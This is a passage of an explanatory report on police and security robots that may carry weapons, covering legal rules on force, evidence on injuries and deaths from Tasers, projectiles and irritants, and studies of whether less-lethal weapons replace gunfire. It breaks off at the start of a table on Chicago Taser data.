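# Armed Police and Security Robots: What Force They May Carry and Who Controls It

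## Armed robots, less-lethal weapons and the rules on police force

Police forces and security companies use robots to inspect bombs, search buildings, patrol car parks and fly to emergencies. Almost all these robots are unarmed. A few have carried tear gas or pepper spray, and in 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb that a robot had carried to him. Few laws settle what weapons, if any, a police or security robot should carry. The answer depends as much on who decides to use the weapon, and under what rules, as on the robot itself.

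The term "armed robot" covers any ground robot or drone that carries a device meant to injure, incapacitate or restrain a person, even if the device is not meant to kill, as with pepper spray. A robot that can release smoke bombs is a borderline case, because smoke mostly hides things and confuses people. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid about $78,000 for one from the Canadian firm Icor, as Kelly reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025).

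### The machines

Legal scholars disagree about what counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines one as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and then acts on the world. This definition is broad enough to include a drone with a human pilot, which is useful because people operate most police robots.

Bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s. The usual model is a low vehicle on tracks or wheels, with cameras and an arm that can pick up a suspicious package. Police also send these robots to suspects, often armed, who have shut themselves in somewhere and refuse to come out. Some models have a speaker and microphone so that officers can negotiate from a distance. The arm can also carry a gas canister or an explosive charge, and police in Dallas killed someone with a charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

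Four-legged robots do much of the same work with better footing. The best known is Spot, from the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. It weighs about 75 pounds (34 kg), climbs stairs, and can open doors if it has the optional arm. Prices start at around $100,000. A Massachusetts trooper who operates one told Kelly that the battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone.

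The wheeled patrol robot is closer to a moving security camera. The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about 1.6 metres tall and weighs 420 pounds (190 kg). Knightscope lists a top speed of 3 miles an hour, four wide-angle cameras, a thermal camera, four microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights. The robot has no arm. The company told eWeek for *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* that it carries no weapons and can do little beyond recording what happens and making a harsh chirping noise at anyone who attacks it.

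Drones are the most numerous of these robots and the fastest to arrive. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of their headquarters in response to emergency calls, a practice police now call "drone as first responder". The drone streams video to officers still on their way. Drones are worse than ground robots at staying in place and working reliably indoors, both of which matter in sieges.

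### From remote control to autonomy

Isaacs and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum, from machines that a person steers throughout to machines that work toward a given goal on their own.

When police use Spot in a standoff, it is mostly remote-controlled. The operator watches live video from the robot's camera and decides where it goes, using a tablet that resembles a video game controller. Software in a remote-controlled robot may still stop it from hitting a wall the operator has steered it towards, or finish closing its gripper around an object once the operator has pointed it there.

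In supervised operation, the machine carries out a task while a person watches and can step in. First-responder drones increasingly work this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to require a human to fly a police drone to the scene by hand. Newer systems fly the drone from its launchpad automatically, and one operator can handle several at once, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

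The K5 is an autonomous robot, one that carries out a task without a human directing each step. Staff map the site and mark areas the robot should avoid. It then patrols for two and a half to three hours at a time and returns to its charger by itself. People remain involved remotely. Clients can change the patrol schedule or order the robot to park, and police dispatchers can watch its video in real time, as Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot* describes. Knightscope's own analysts keep watch for clients that cannot do so all day, such as apartment complexes.

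The same robot can sit at several points on this spectrum. Spot can walk a route without an operator but need a trooper at the controls during a siege. Asking whether an armed robot is autonomous is therefore too coarse. One robot could walk to a door by itself but be unable to fire until a person pressed a button. Another could sit still under constant supervision while software picked out whom to aim at. The second design automates part of the decision to use force, which is a far more serious step than automating movement.

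### How many robots police use

Counts are patchy, and many come from the companies that sell the machines. Boston Dynamics told Kelly in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units with heavier weapons, for sieges and similar incidents) in the United States and Canada use Spot. About 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide, most with industrial customers. Boston Dynamics elsewhere puts the number of US bomb squads at 466. Even if all 60-odd teams were US bomb squads, they would be about one in eight of the total, so "becoming standard" overstates how widely police use Spot so far.

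Drones have spread much faster. In April 2025 the FAA sped up its process for granting the waivers that let public safety agencies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. By February 2026 more than 1,000 US agencies, including fire departments, had received waivers under the faster process. In the seven years before the change, the FAA had granted 976 for first-responder programmes. DroneXL (2026) reported that EFF published the list of agencies on July 23, 2026, from records it had obtained from the government. Not every agency on the list has started a programme. CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, estimated that 1,700 agencies use drones but only several dozen had a first-responder programme, though it said the exact number is unknown.

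There is no good figure for how many patrol robots are in use. Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) gives 434 clients in 42 states and "more than 10,000 Machines & Agents in Network", a total that combines different things and does not show how many K5 robots are on patrol.

Police rarely use robots to deploy force, according to Isaacs and colleagues, and Seattle's new robot is a more typical purchase. In November 2026 the Seattle police announced that their bomb squad had a Spot, which cost about $360,000 and was paid for largely with a federal grant. The squad also has five robots on treads, some of them nearly 20 years old according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). An operator up to a mile away can have the Spot open a door, pick up a suspected bomb and put it in a safe container. A second Spot is on the way, but the police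 have not explained why they need it or how often they have used the first.

The announcement came well after the purchase. A police spokesman said the robot arrived before that summer's football World Cup, according to The Seattle Focal's *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026). The small local outlet also reports that the city council approved the grant unanimously on April 14 without discussing the robot, and that the city finished its privacy review three days later. Police say the review came before the vote. Whichever account is right, elected officials are unlikely to give much scrutiny to a robot that appears only briefly in a package of grants.

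Seattle's police say that their Spot robot cannot be equipped with weapons, does not use AI to make independent decisions and has no facial recognition, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). "Cannot" should probably be read with care, because Spot has an arm that carries objects and the clear barrier to arming it is the contract of sale. When nearly 300 Boston Dynamics employees petitioned against the sale of four modified Spots to ICE, the company's interim chief executive replied that its terms prohibit customers from weaponising the robots, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026). The City of Portland, Oregon, makes a narrower claim about its police robot, saying that it "is unarmed" and will not go on patrol, though officers may send it towards an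 armed suspect.

### Less-lethal weapons

Most proposals for armed robots involve weapons other than guns. A less-lethal weapon is designed to subdue a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. It can still kill, which is why police now mostly say "less-lethal" instead of the older "non-lethal".

A conducted energy device, of which Taser is the best-known brand, uses electric current to disable a person or cause pain. It mainly works by firing barbed darts that trail thin wires. Current passing between two darts makes the muscles contract, and the person usually loses control of their body and falls. The effect is much weaker if the darts miss or land too close together. An officer can also press most models directly against the body, which causes pain but does not lock the muscles in the same way.

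Chemical irritants inflame the eyes, skin and airways. Police usually aim pepper spray, which is made from an extract of chilli peppers, at one person's face. With tear gas, they more often fill a space to disperse a crowd or drive someone out of a building, and everyone there breathes it.

A kinetic impact projectile is a rubber, plastic, foam or beanbag round meant to hurt without penetrating. Officers fire these rounds from shotguns or launchers. Aim matters because a round that is tolerable on the thigh may cause catastrophic injury to the eye.

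Some other devices are made with robots in mind. Axon, which makes the Taser, bought a firm whose drones can carry what it calls a "sound distraction system". It lets off five bangs of 165 decibels each. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a handgun shot measures about 140 decibels, and the scale is logarithmic, so the difference is much larger than it looks.

### The rules on force

American law on police force rests mainly on two Supreme Court cases about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed fifteen-year-old, in the back of the head as he climbed a fence to escape after a burglary. State law allowed officers to use all necessary means to stop a fleeing suspect. The Court held that shooting someone is a seizure, and that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing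 person only if they have probable cause to believe the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the test for all force used in an arrest or stop. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries during the encounter. The Court adopted a test of "objective reasonableness", which asks whether a reasonable officer on the scene, with the facts this officer had and without hindsight, could have used that force. The officer's motives do not count. Judges look especially at how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed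 an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. They must also take into account that officers often have to decide in a split second. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Court added that judges must consider the whole encounter and not just the moment of danger.

The test applies to less-lethal weapons too. In *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), a federal appeals court classified a Taser fired in dart mode as an "intermediate, significant level of force" and found its use excessive against an unarmed man whom an officer had stopped for a seat belt violation.

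Reasonable force need not be the least harmful force available. In *Plakas v. Drinski* (1994), the family of a man shot by a deputy argued that the police should have tried chemical spray or a dog first. Another appeals court said the Constitution does not require officers to use every feasible alternative before a justified shooting. Some courts do weigh the alternatives, and state law or department policy can require more. But under the reasoning in *Plakas*, a police department that owned a robot with a Taser would have no constitutional duty to send it in before an officer fired a gun.

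The international standard is stricter. The UN Basic Principles on police use of force and guns, which date from 1990, rest on necessity and proportionality. Necessity means that officers try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and use force only if those means fail or show no promise of working. Proportionality means that the force must match the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. Officers may fire at people only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related cases, and may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Principles also encourage governments to develop incapacitating weapons, so that officers need guns less often, but ask them to evaluate those weapons carefully and control their use. The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind American courts, though human rights courts draw on them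 when interpreting the right to life.

A private guard has much less authority than a police officer. In most US states a guard may do roughly what any citizen may, such as defend people from attack, remove trespassers for the owner and, in limited circumstances, hold someone until the police arrive. The Fourth Amendment generally restrains only the government, so someone injured by a guard would normally sue under state law for assault or negligence, and *Graham* would not apply.

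## Injuries and deaths from less-lethal weapons

Whether force is reasonable depends partly on how much harm it is likely to do. Judging this for a less-lethal weapon requires knowing how often it injures or kills people and how often it has no effect, since an officer whose Taser fails may reach for a gun. Researchers have decent figures on some of this, but the figures on deaths are poor and easy to misread. The Taser's manufacturer and its critics have disputed the death figures for that weapon for years.

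### Conducted energy devices

A Taser works at a distance only if both of its darts complete a circuit through the body. Each dart has to lodge in the skin or stop within about an inch of it, so a heavy coat or loose shirt can stop the weapon from working. The current comes in rapid pulses, normally for five seconds per trigger pull. If the darts land close together, the current crosses little muscle and mainly causes pain.

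A Taser's darts leave the weapon at a slight angle to each other, so the gap between them is roughly the distance to the target multiplied by the tangent of that angle. Axon recommends a gap of at least 12 inches. Its X26 model, with an angle of 8 degrees, needs about 7 feet to reach that, and the X2, at 7 degrees, needs about 9. *When Tasers Fail*, an investigation by Gilbert, Caputo and Hing (2019) for the US newsroom APM Reports, found from police records that officers in New York and Fort Worth fired about 75% of their Taser shots from 7 feet or less. They were therefore mostly too close for the weapon to work well.

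Axon widened the angle between the probes to 12 degrees in the Taser 7, released in 2018 for use from as close as 4 feet. The newer Taser 10 has no fixed angle, because the officer aims each probe separately and any two can complete the circuit. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025) write in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* that a Taser fired from a drone may have to shock someone for longer, because officers are further away.

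The death of Phil Grenon in Burlington, Vermont, in March 2016 shows how a Taser can fail even when officers have hours to prepare. Grenon, who was 76 and mentally ill, met police at his apartment door with a knife in each hand. An officer fired a Taser as Grenon slammed the door, but it had no effect. Nearly four hours later, police went in and found him standing silently in the shower, still holding the knives. An officer fired an X2 at him from 3 or 4 feet away. At that range, the X2's darts, which spread at a 7-degree angle, land only about 4 to 6 inches apart. Grenon screamed, pulled out a dart and came at the officers with the knives. Another officer's Taser also failed, and a third officer shot and killed him. The police chief, Brandon del Pozo, later said the Tasers had hurt Grenon enough to enrage him without incapacitating him.

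Gilbert and colleagues got usable data from 12 large US police departments. Officers rated their Tasers effective from 55% of the time in Indianapolis to 80% in El Paso, and seven departments were below 70%. In 2015, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had put the success rate in real encounters at 80 to 95%.

The departments' figures are not comparable. Los Angeles counts every trigger pull, while New York counts each officer's Taser once. If an officer fires three times and only the third shock works, Los Angeles records a success rate of 33% and New York records 100%. Axon objects that most of the data leave out people who gave up at the sight of the weapon. Including them would give a better measure of how useful a Taser is overall, but not of how often it works once an officer has fired.

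Newer Tasers may also have been less effective because they were weaker. From 2009 Axon released models with roughly half the electrical charge of the X26, saying they would be safer for suspects. Officers in New York, Los Angeles and Houston rated these models 6 to 7 percentage points less effective than the old ones. Axon says its tests show the newer models work just as well, but the only public study Gilbert and colleagues found in support had four volunteers. Karen Taylor, a former Houston officer, sued in 2017, arguing that her Taser's pulses were dangerously weak. Axon called the claim baseless, according to APM Reports (2019).

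Gilbert and colleagues also identified 258 fatal police shootings in 2015–2017 that followed a failed Taser shot. They argue that most of those people would probably have lived if the Taser had worked. That seems right for many of them, though police might have shot some anyway if no Taser had been available. More worryingly, in 106 of the cases the person became more violent after the shock. In those cases the Taser may have made a shooting more likely, as it probably did with Grenon.

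When a Taser works, the most common injuries are small puncture wounds from the darts. Serious injuries often come from falling, because a person whose muscles have locked cannot put their hands out. A dart can also hit an eye, and the current can damage muscle. It may also disturb the heart, though this is disputed.

The best-known field study covered every Taser use against a suspect at six US police agencies over three years, involving 1,201 people. Doctors reviewed the police and medical records. William Bozeman and colleagues reported in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* (2009) that only three people, or 0.25%, had injuries worse than mild. Two had bleeding or other injury inside the skull after falls, and one had a rapid breakdown of muscle tissue. Two other people died in custody, but medical examiners did not think the Taser had contributed to either death.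 The US Department of Justice's research arm paid for the study, so manufacturer funding is not a concern. Bozeman warned in Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Nationwide Taser® Study Finds Serious Injuries Rare after Taser Use* (2009) that the result did not mean injuries and deaths were impossible.

The study is good evidence that serious injury is uncommon, but it is too small to give a precise estimate of the death rate. When a study of *n* people records no deaths, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is one in 400. A weapon that killed one person in a thousand would have about a 30% chance of killing nobody in a study of this size.

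Laboratory studies are also reassuring, but their volunteers don't represent the people police use Tasers on. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 of these studies and found no evidence that Taser shocks harm health. Most of the volunteers were healthy, often police officers, and 19 of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. Researchers often attached the wires with clips instead of firing darts. Axon paid at least part of the cost of 17 studies. A few results did suggest harm. One study of 24 US Air Force personnel recorded changes in heart rhythm that suggested a risk of a dangerous arrhythmia, and another found that students' memory and verbal learning declined for up to an hour. Baliatsas and colleagues conclude that this research is unlikely to represent what happens on the street.

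The clearest gap in the research is on long exposures. In 30 of the 33 studies, no shock lasted more than 15 seconds. The Police Executive Research Forum, a US policing organisation, recommended a 15-second limit in 2011, and by 2013 Axon's training manual cited concerns about exceeding it. Associated Press' *In hundreds of deadly police encounters, officers broke multiple safety guidelines* (2024) counted 538 deaths after encounters involving Tasers. In at least 180 of them, officers had fired more than three times or for more than 15 seconds in total. Two officers in Wilson, Oklahoma, shocked a man 53 times, and a court convicted both of murder.

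In 2009 Axon began advising police to aim at the back or abdomen instead of the chest where possible, partly to avoid what it called a "remote potential risk of cardiac effect". In a memo, the company gave defence against lawsuits as the main reason. Consistent with most of the evidence, the German cardiologists Ackmann and Steven (2024) conclude in *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)* that Tasers have a good safety profile overall but can, in rare cases, cause life-threatening harm.

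### Kinetic impact projectiles

Many kinetic impact projectiles leave the barrel as fast as live ammunition. Their broad shape is meant to slow them in flight and spread the impact over a larger area, but it also makes them inaccurate.

At close range, a kinetic impact projectile carries enough energy to penetrate the skin or crush what lies beneath it. At long range, an officer who aims at a thigh may hit a face or another person. Manufacturers publish minimum distances, but according to *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), these vary between weapons and countries and have not been well validated.

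Haar and colleagues reviewed 26 studies covering 1,984 people injured by these rounds. Fifty-three of them died and 300 were permanently disabled, mostly by loss of sight or abdominal injuries. Of the 2,135 injuries to survivors, 71% were severe, meaning they needed professional medical care. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while 738 injuries to arms and legs caused 7 permanent disabilities. About half the deaths came from hits to the head or neck. Eight of the studies linked injuries to firing distance, mostly to shots fired from closer than the instructions allowed, though the exact distance usually couldn't be established.

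These numbers need careful interpretation because the review covers a wide range of weapons. Rounds containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities. They include the rubber-coated metal bullets that soldiers and police used in Israel and the Palestinian territories, which are very different from the foam rounds many American police carry. But they also include beanbag rounds, which contain lead pellets. Foam and hollow-tipped rounds may cause fewer deep wounds, although Haar and colleagues stress that they can still fly unpredictably.

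Less-lethal projectiles continue to cause serious injuries, and hits to the chest can kill. A college student who lost an eye to a projectile at a Los Angeles protest in 2026 sued the US government that November (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *College student sues federal government after losing eye during No Kings protest*). During the 2020 protests, one Los Angeles hospital treated 14 people for projectile injuries in two days (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021, *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles*). In Yunnan, China, two people died in 2008 after police fired rubber rounds that struck them in the chest. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets* includes this case and dozens of chest injuries from Los Angeles in 2025.

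Most of these reports concern weapons used on crowds. In a siege, the risk of hitting a bystander should be lower, because a single suspect who stands still is an easier target. The risk from firing too close may well be higher, because a bedroom or hallway is often shorter than the minimum firing distance.

### Tear gas and pepper spray

The usual "tear gas" is CS, a solid that a canister or grenade disperses as a fine aerosol. Pepper spray contains OC, a chilli extract. The effects of both normally fade after the person reaches fresh air, but someone in a locked bathroom may be unable to do so.

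The companion review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), covers 31 studies from 11 countries in which these chemicals injured 5,131 people. Two people died. The number of permanent disabilities is 58 in the abstract but 67 elsewhere in the paper. These disabilities include blindness, lasting breathing problems and persistent psychiatric symptoms. Of 9,261 separate injuries, 8.7% were severe.

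That average depends heavily on one American study of pepper spray reports to a poison control system, which accounted for over 3,600 of the injured people. Within the review, 28% of injuries from CS were severe, compared with 6% of those from OC. The people and circumstances differed so much that Haar and colleagues declined to compare the two, so these figures don't show that CS is almost five times as dangerous.

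One of the two people who died, a man in Bahrain, stopped breathing after someone fired CS inside his home. The other, in Nepal, was hit in the head by a tear gas projectile. Canisters and other munitions caused 231 injuries by striking people, and 63 of these were severe, including lost eyes and limbs. A launcher that fires gas through a window therefore exposes people inside to both the gas and the impact of a heavy projectile.

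Enclosed rooms make the chemical itself more dangerous. If the gas mixes evenly, its concentration is the amount released divided by the volume of the room, so a canister produces ten times the concentration in a bedroom of 30 cubic metres as in a hall of 300. There is also no wind to carry the gas away. Someone who stays twice as long breathes in roughly twice the dose, so the largest dose goes to the person who will not leave, or who cannot because they are drunk, injured or too frightened of the police outside. Children and people with asthma in the same room are at greater risk still. Officers deciding how many canisters to send in have no well-established threshold for a lethal dose to guide them.

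Irritants also fail. Before police fired the last Tasers at Grenon, an officer shot eight PepperBalls (paintball-like rounds filled with irritant powder) at the shower wall above his head. Grenon gave one small cough, while the officers all had coughing fits. Gilbert and colleagues report that the sergeant told himself to "never use Pepperball again inside of close quarters". Irritants rely on pain and discomfort, and someone in severe mental distress may not react to either as expected.

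Pepper spray still looks relatively mild when police use it on one person in the open. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* analysed 2,348 incidents at 17 US agencies and found that chemical agents carried a lower risk of hospital treatment or death than other less-lethal weapons. Police dogs carried the highest risk. But the danger of pepper spray also depends on how it is delivered. Some pepper guns fire a jet of liquid at about 80 metres per second, and *Fatal, self-inflicted injury caused by a pepper spray gun*, a recent case report, describes a death from one.

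Lasting harm from heavy or repeated exposure is less certain. *Collateral damage*, a 2025 study of protesters, found abnormal heart tracings more often in people who had been around chemical agents than in a comparison group. It did not find worse symptoms in people who had attended on more days. One would expect that pattern if the gas were the cause, although a single heavy exposure might be enough. For now, these findings justify little beyond more research.

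### Noise, strobes and nets

Acoustic devices use loud sound to cause pain or startle people. Even a single very loud bang can cause permanent hearing loss or ringing in the ears. American workplace rules advise against any exposure to impulse noise above 140 decibels. Axon's device produces 165 decibels, which is about 18 times the sound pressure of that level if both are measured at the same distance. Hard walls reflect the sound, so the danger is greater in a small room. The devices don't work on people who are deaf, and they are much less effective on people wearing good ear protection.

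Strobe lights dazzle and disorient people, who may fall because they cannot see properly. The lights can also trigger seizures in the small minority of people with photosensitive epilepsy. Closing one's eyes or turning away prevents most of the effect.

Nets and similar restraints, such as a cord that wraps around the legs, are meant to hold a person without causing pain. Falls are the obvious hazard with these too, particularly if the person is running or on stairs. A cord that misses the legs or catches on furniture does not restrain the person.

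The main comparison of police injury rates by type of force, by Nielsen and colleagues, covers none of these devices, so it has no figure to compare with the Taser's. A low number of reported injuries would be weak evidence that these devices are safer, because police use them far less often.

### Why deaths among the injured are not a death rate

Of the 1,984 injured people in the projectile review, 53 (2.7%) died. This is the death rate among the injured people in the review, not the chance that a rubber bullet kills the person it hits. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, confused the two when it reported that 3% of people "hit by the projectiles" had died.

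The trouble is that most people whom a projectile merely bruises go home and never appear in a medical study. What a police department needs to know is how many people die per use, and that takes another number:

deaths per person hit = deaths per person in the studies × share of people hit who end up in the studies

Haar and colleagues say their data do not allow a precise estimate of how common deaths are. Their review covers 1,984 injured people, 53 of whom died, but not the total number of people hit. If 100,000 people had been hit and there were no other deaths, the death rate per person hit would be about 0.05%. If only 10,000 had been hit, it would be about 0.5%. Both totals are hypothetical, and the review is consistent with either. The number of shots fired would also differ from the number of people hit, because many shots miss.

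Missing cases can make the weapons look either more or less dangerous than they are. Hospitals and journals are more likely to write up dramatic injuries, which raises the apparent death rate. But police forces often do not publish deaths, and some injured protesters avoid hospitals because they fear arrest, which can hide serious harm. Haar and colleagues think the recorded number of injuries from chemical irritants is probably a large underestimate.

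The 180 Taser deaths that followed repeated or long shocks could be misread in a similar way. They make up a third of the 538 Taser deaths, but this shows extra risk only if fewer than a third of people who survive a Taser receive such shocks. That is probably true, since a standard shock lasts five seconds, but the Associated Press data cannot confirm it because they cover only people who died.

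Studies based on police use-of-force records avoid part of this problem because they include people who were not injured. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 such studies, nearly all American. The table gives the average share of people injured, weighted by the number of incidents in each study.

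| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Conducted energy device | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

The ranking of less-lethal weapons is believable at the top and bottom, where pepper spray and dogs stay in place, but the numbers are unreliable. Injury rates for conducted energy devices such as Tasers range from 0% to 75.6% across individual studies, and the high figure for dogs in the right-hand column rests on one study. Some researchers count the dart punctures that almost every successful Taser shot causes, and others leave them out. This also explains why the Taser injury rate is a quarter here but only 0.25% in Bozeman's study, which excludes mild injuries. Nielsen and colleagues left out projectiles, so the table cannot show whether a Taser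 is safer than a beanbag round.

### Deaths after police force, and who or what caused them

No US government agency keeps a reliable count of deaths after Taser use, so most of what is known comes from journalists. Reuters (2017) found 1,005 people in the United States who died between 1983 and July 2017 after encounters in which police used a Taser. Reporters obtained official cause-of-death rulings for 712 of them, and in 153 of those cases a coroner or medical examiner named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* (So, 2020) updated the Reuters total to 1,081 deaths by the end of 2018. At least 32% of the dead were Black, compared with 14% of the population.

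The Associated Press documented 1,036 deaths from 2012 through 2021 after police used force other than guns, an average of two a week. Medical officials blamed the police at least in part for about half of the deaths, according to *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024). About 30% of the encounters involved someone who was hurting others or posed a danger. In about a quarter, the person was not threatening anyone or had committed at most a minor offence.

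The true number is higher, because the reporters required official records for each case and some states keep those records secret. They also left out about 100 deaths that they could not confirm (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024, *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force*). The Reuters and Associated Press totals cover overlapping periods and include some of the same deaths, so adding them would count some people twice.

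Very few of these deaths have only one possible cause. Officers held the person face down in at least 740 of the 1,036 cases, which can restrict breathing and strain the heart. Many of the dead had taken drugs or had heart disease. At least 94 had also received a sedative injection, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation into fatal police encounters involving injections of sedatives*. A recent case in Mesa, Arizona, is typical. After Eric Baker died in police custody, an autopsy found a dozen or more Taser wounds, broken ribs and a fractured skull, according to Wirtz (2026), *Mesa Police custody death ruled homicide*. In a medical examiner's ruling, "homicide" means that another person's actions contributed to the death. The ruling does not establish that anyone committed a crime or which injury was fatal.

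Axon told Reuters that its weapons could be blamed for only 24 deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires that the Taser had started. It attributes the others to drugs, heart problems or other kinds of force. According to Longreads, the company also complains that the Reuters total exaggerates the danger by implying that Tasers caused every death on the list. The complaint has some merit, because families brought wrongful death lawsuits over 442 of the 1,005 deaths, and the Taser was the only force they complained of in just 120 of those cases.

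Critics such as Criminal Legal News reply that Axon should ask whether the person would have died if police had not used the Taser. Someone with an enlarged heart might have lived for decades without the shock. On this view, the heart condition and the shock are both causes, so citing the condition does not rule out the shock. Of 159 deaths that coroners eventually blamed at least partly on the Taser, 68 involved heart conditions, according to Reuters figures carried by VOA.

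The critics' argument is stronger, at least for policing. Police rarely know whether a stranger has a bad heart, and they have to choose weapons for the people they meet. Axon's figure of 24 also excludes every death in which the current might have disturbed the heart, even though the company has warned about that possibility since 2009. But the critics' test is hard to apply to a particular death, because nobody can rerun the struggle without the Taser, and an electrical disturbance of the heart may leave nothing for a pathologist to find.

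The official rulings are also less independent than they look. According to GIJN's *How They Did It*, an account of the Reuters investigation, Axon worked to ensure that experts it paid were often the first to advise on a death. For years some medical examiners blamed deaths in custody on "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that could kill by itself. The US National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing the diagnosis in 2023. In an audit that Maryland's attorney general published in 2025, outside pathologists re-examined 87 deaths that followed restraint by police or other officers. They unanimously judged 36 to be homicides, though the state's medical examiner had classified them as something else.

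The apparent risk of death from a Taser varies about fortyfold depending on which deaths are counted. Axon put the number of Taser uses in the field at nearly 4 million over 25 years. Dividing that by all 1,005 deaths on the Reuters list gives about one death per 4,000 uses. Counting only the 153 deaths in which an official blamed the Taser gives one per 26,000, and using Axon's count of 24 gives one per 167,000. These are rough figures rather than proper estimates, because the 4 million is the company's own number, may include other countries and covers slightly different years from the deaths. The 153 is also probably too low, since Reuters could not get rulings for 293 of the deaths. Bozeman's 1,201 cases are far too few to show which rate is right.

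## Whether less-lethal weapons replace gunfire or add to the use of force

Even at one death per 4,000 uses, a Taser is far less deadly than a gun. But whether Tasers save lives depends on what the police would have done without them. If an officer would otherwise have fired a gun, using the Taser is a substitution. If the officer would have kept talking or waited, it is an added use of force.

Supporters of armed robots usually think of cases where a less-lethal weapon would replace gunfire, such as a gunman behind a door. Critics worry more that police would use the weapon when they would otherwise have used less force or none. A police department could easily use the same weapon in both ways in the same week.

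Many cases are harder to classify. Officers often use a Taser instead of wrestling someone to the ground. Police policies generally rank a Taser as more force than a wrestling hold, so by that ranking the Taser adds to the force used. But struggles on the ground also injure people, so the Taser could count as a substitute if force is ranked by the harm it does.

Researchers cannot observe what an officer would have done without a less-lethal weapon, so they compare incidents, periods or shifts with and without one. The results depend a lot on which comparison they choose.

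### Safer incidents, but sometimes more of them

The best-known American study, *Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009), analysed 24,380 incidents at 12 police departments between 1998 and 2007. Suspects' odds of injury were 65% lower when officers used a Taser or similar device, and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. Tasers made no clear difference to officers' injuries.

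If 40% of people would otherwise be hurt, a 65% fall in the odds of injury lowers that share to about 19%, or roughly half. *A Multi-Method Evaluation of Police Use of Force Outcomes* (Smith, Kaminski and colleagues, 2010), the fuller report on this research, put the reduction in the odds at 51 to 59% in models that also accounted for whether the suspect resisted. Taser use was associated with 48% lower odds of suspect injury in Seattle but had no detectable effect in Richland County, South Carolina.

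Officers may choose to use a Taser in situations that are less likely to injure anyone anyway. The researchers could not fully correct for this because the records don't include how long each encounter lasted or whether the suspect was drunk.

A bigger problem for measuring added use is that the study covers only incidents in which police had already used force. Suppose officers start using Tasers on people they would previously have talked to, and most of these people suffer only dart punctures, which the researchers did not count as injuries where they could identify them. The injury rate per incident would then fall even though police were hurting more people.

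Something like this may have happened in Orlando, Florida, where officers began using Tasers in February 2003. Smith and colleagues give enough data to separate the number of incidents from the risk in each one:

suspects injured per month = incidents per month × share of incidents with an injured suspect

Before Tasers: 31.0 × 0.491 = 15.2

After Tasers: 49.6 × 0.375 = 18.6

Suspects were less likely to be injured in any one incident, but 22% more of them were injured each month. Officer injuries fell both per incident and per month, with the monthly figure dropping from 5.4 to 3.3.

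In Austin, Texas, by contrast, recorded use-of-force incidents fell from 123 to 97 a month, and injured suspects from 43 to 32. But force in Austin was already declining before most officers had Tasers, and some incidents appear more than once in the city's data. Neither city had a comparison group, so shifts in crime or reporting could explain much of the change in each.

The National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research arm, acknowledged in its summary of the research that officers may turn to a Taser too early instead of relying on their skill at resolving conflict. Interviews with officers and trainers hinted at this "lazy cop syndrome".

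### Chicago

In March 2010 the Chicago police issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. Until then only sergeants and field training officers had carried them. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) used those senior officers as a comparison group, since their access to Tasers did not change. Its data cover 36,112 reported incidents from 2005 to 2015, including 733 with firearms, far more than earlier studies had.

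The table gives incidents per 100 officers per month. "Sergeants" includes the field training officers.

| | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
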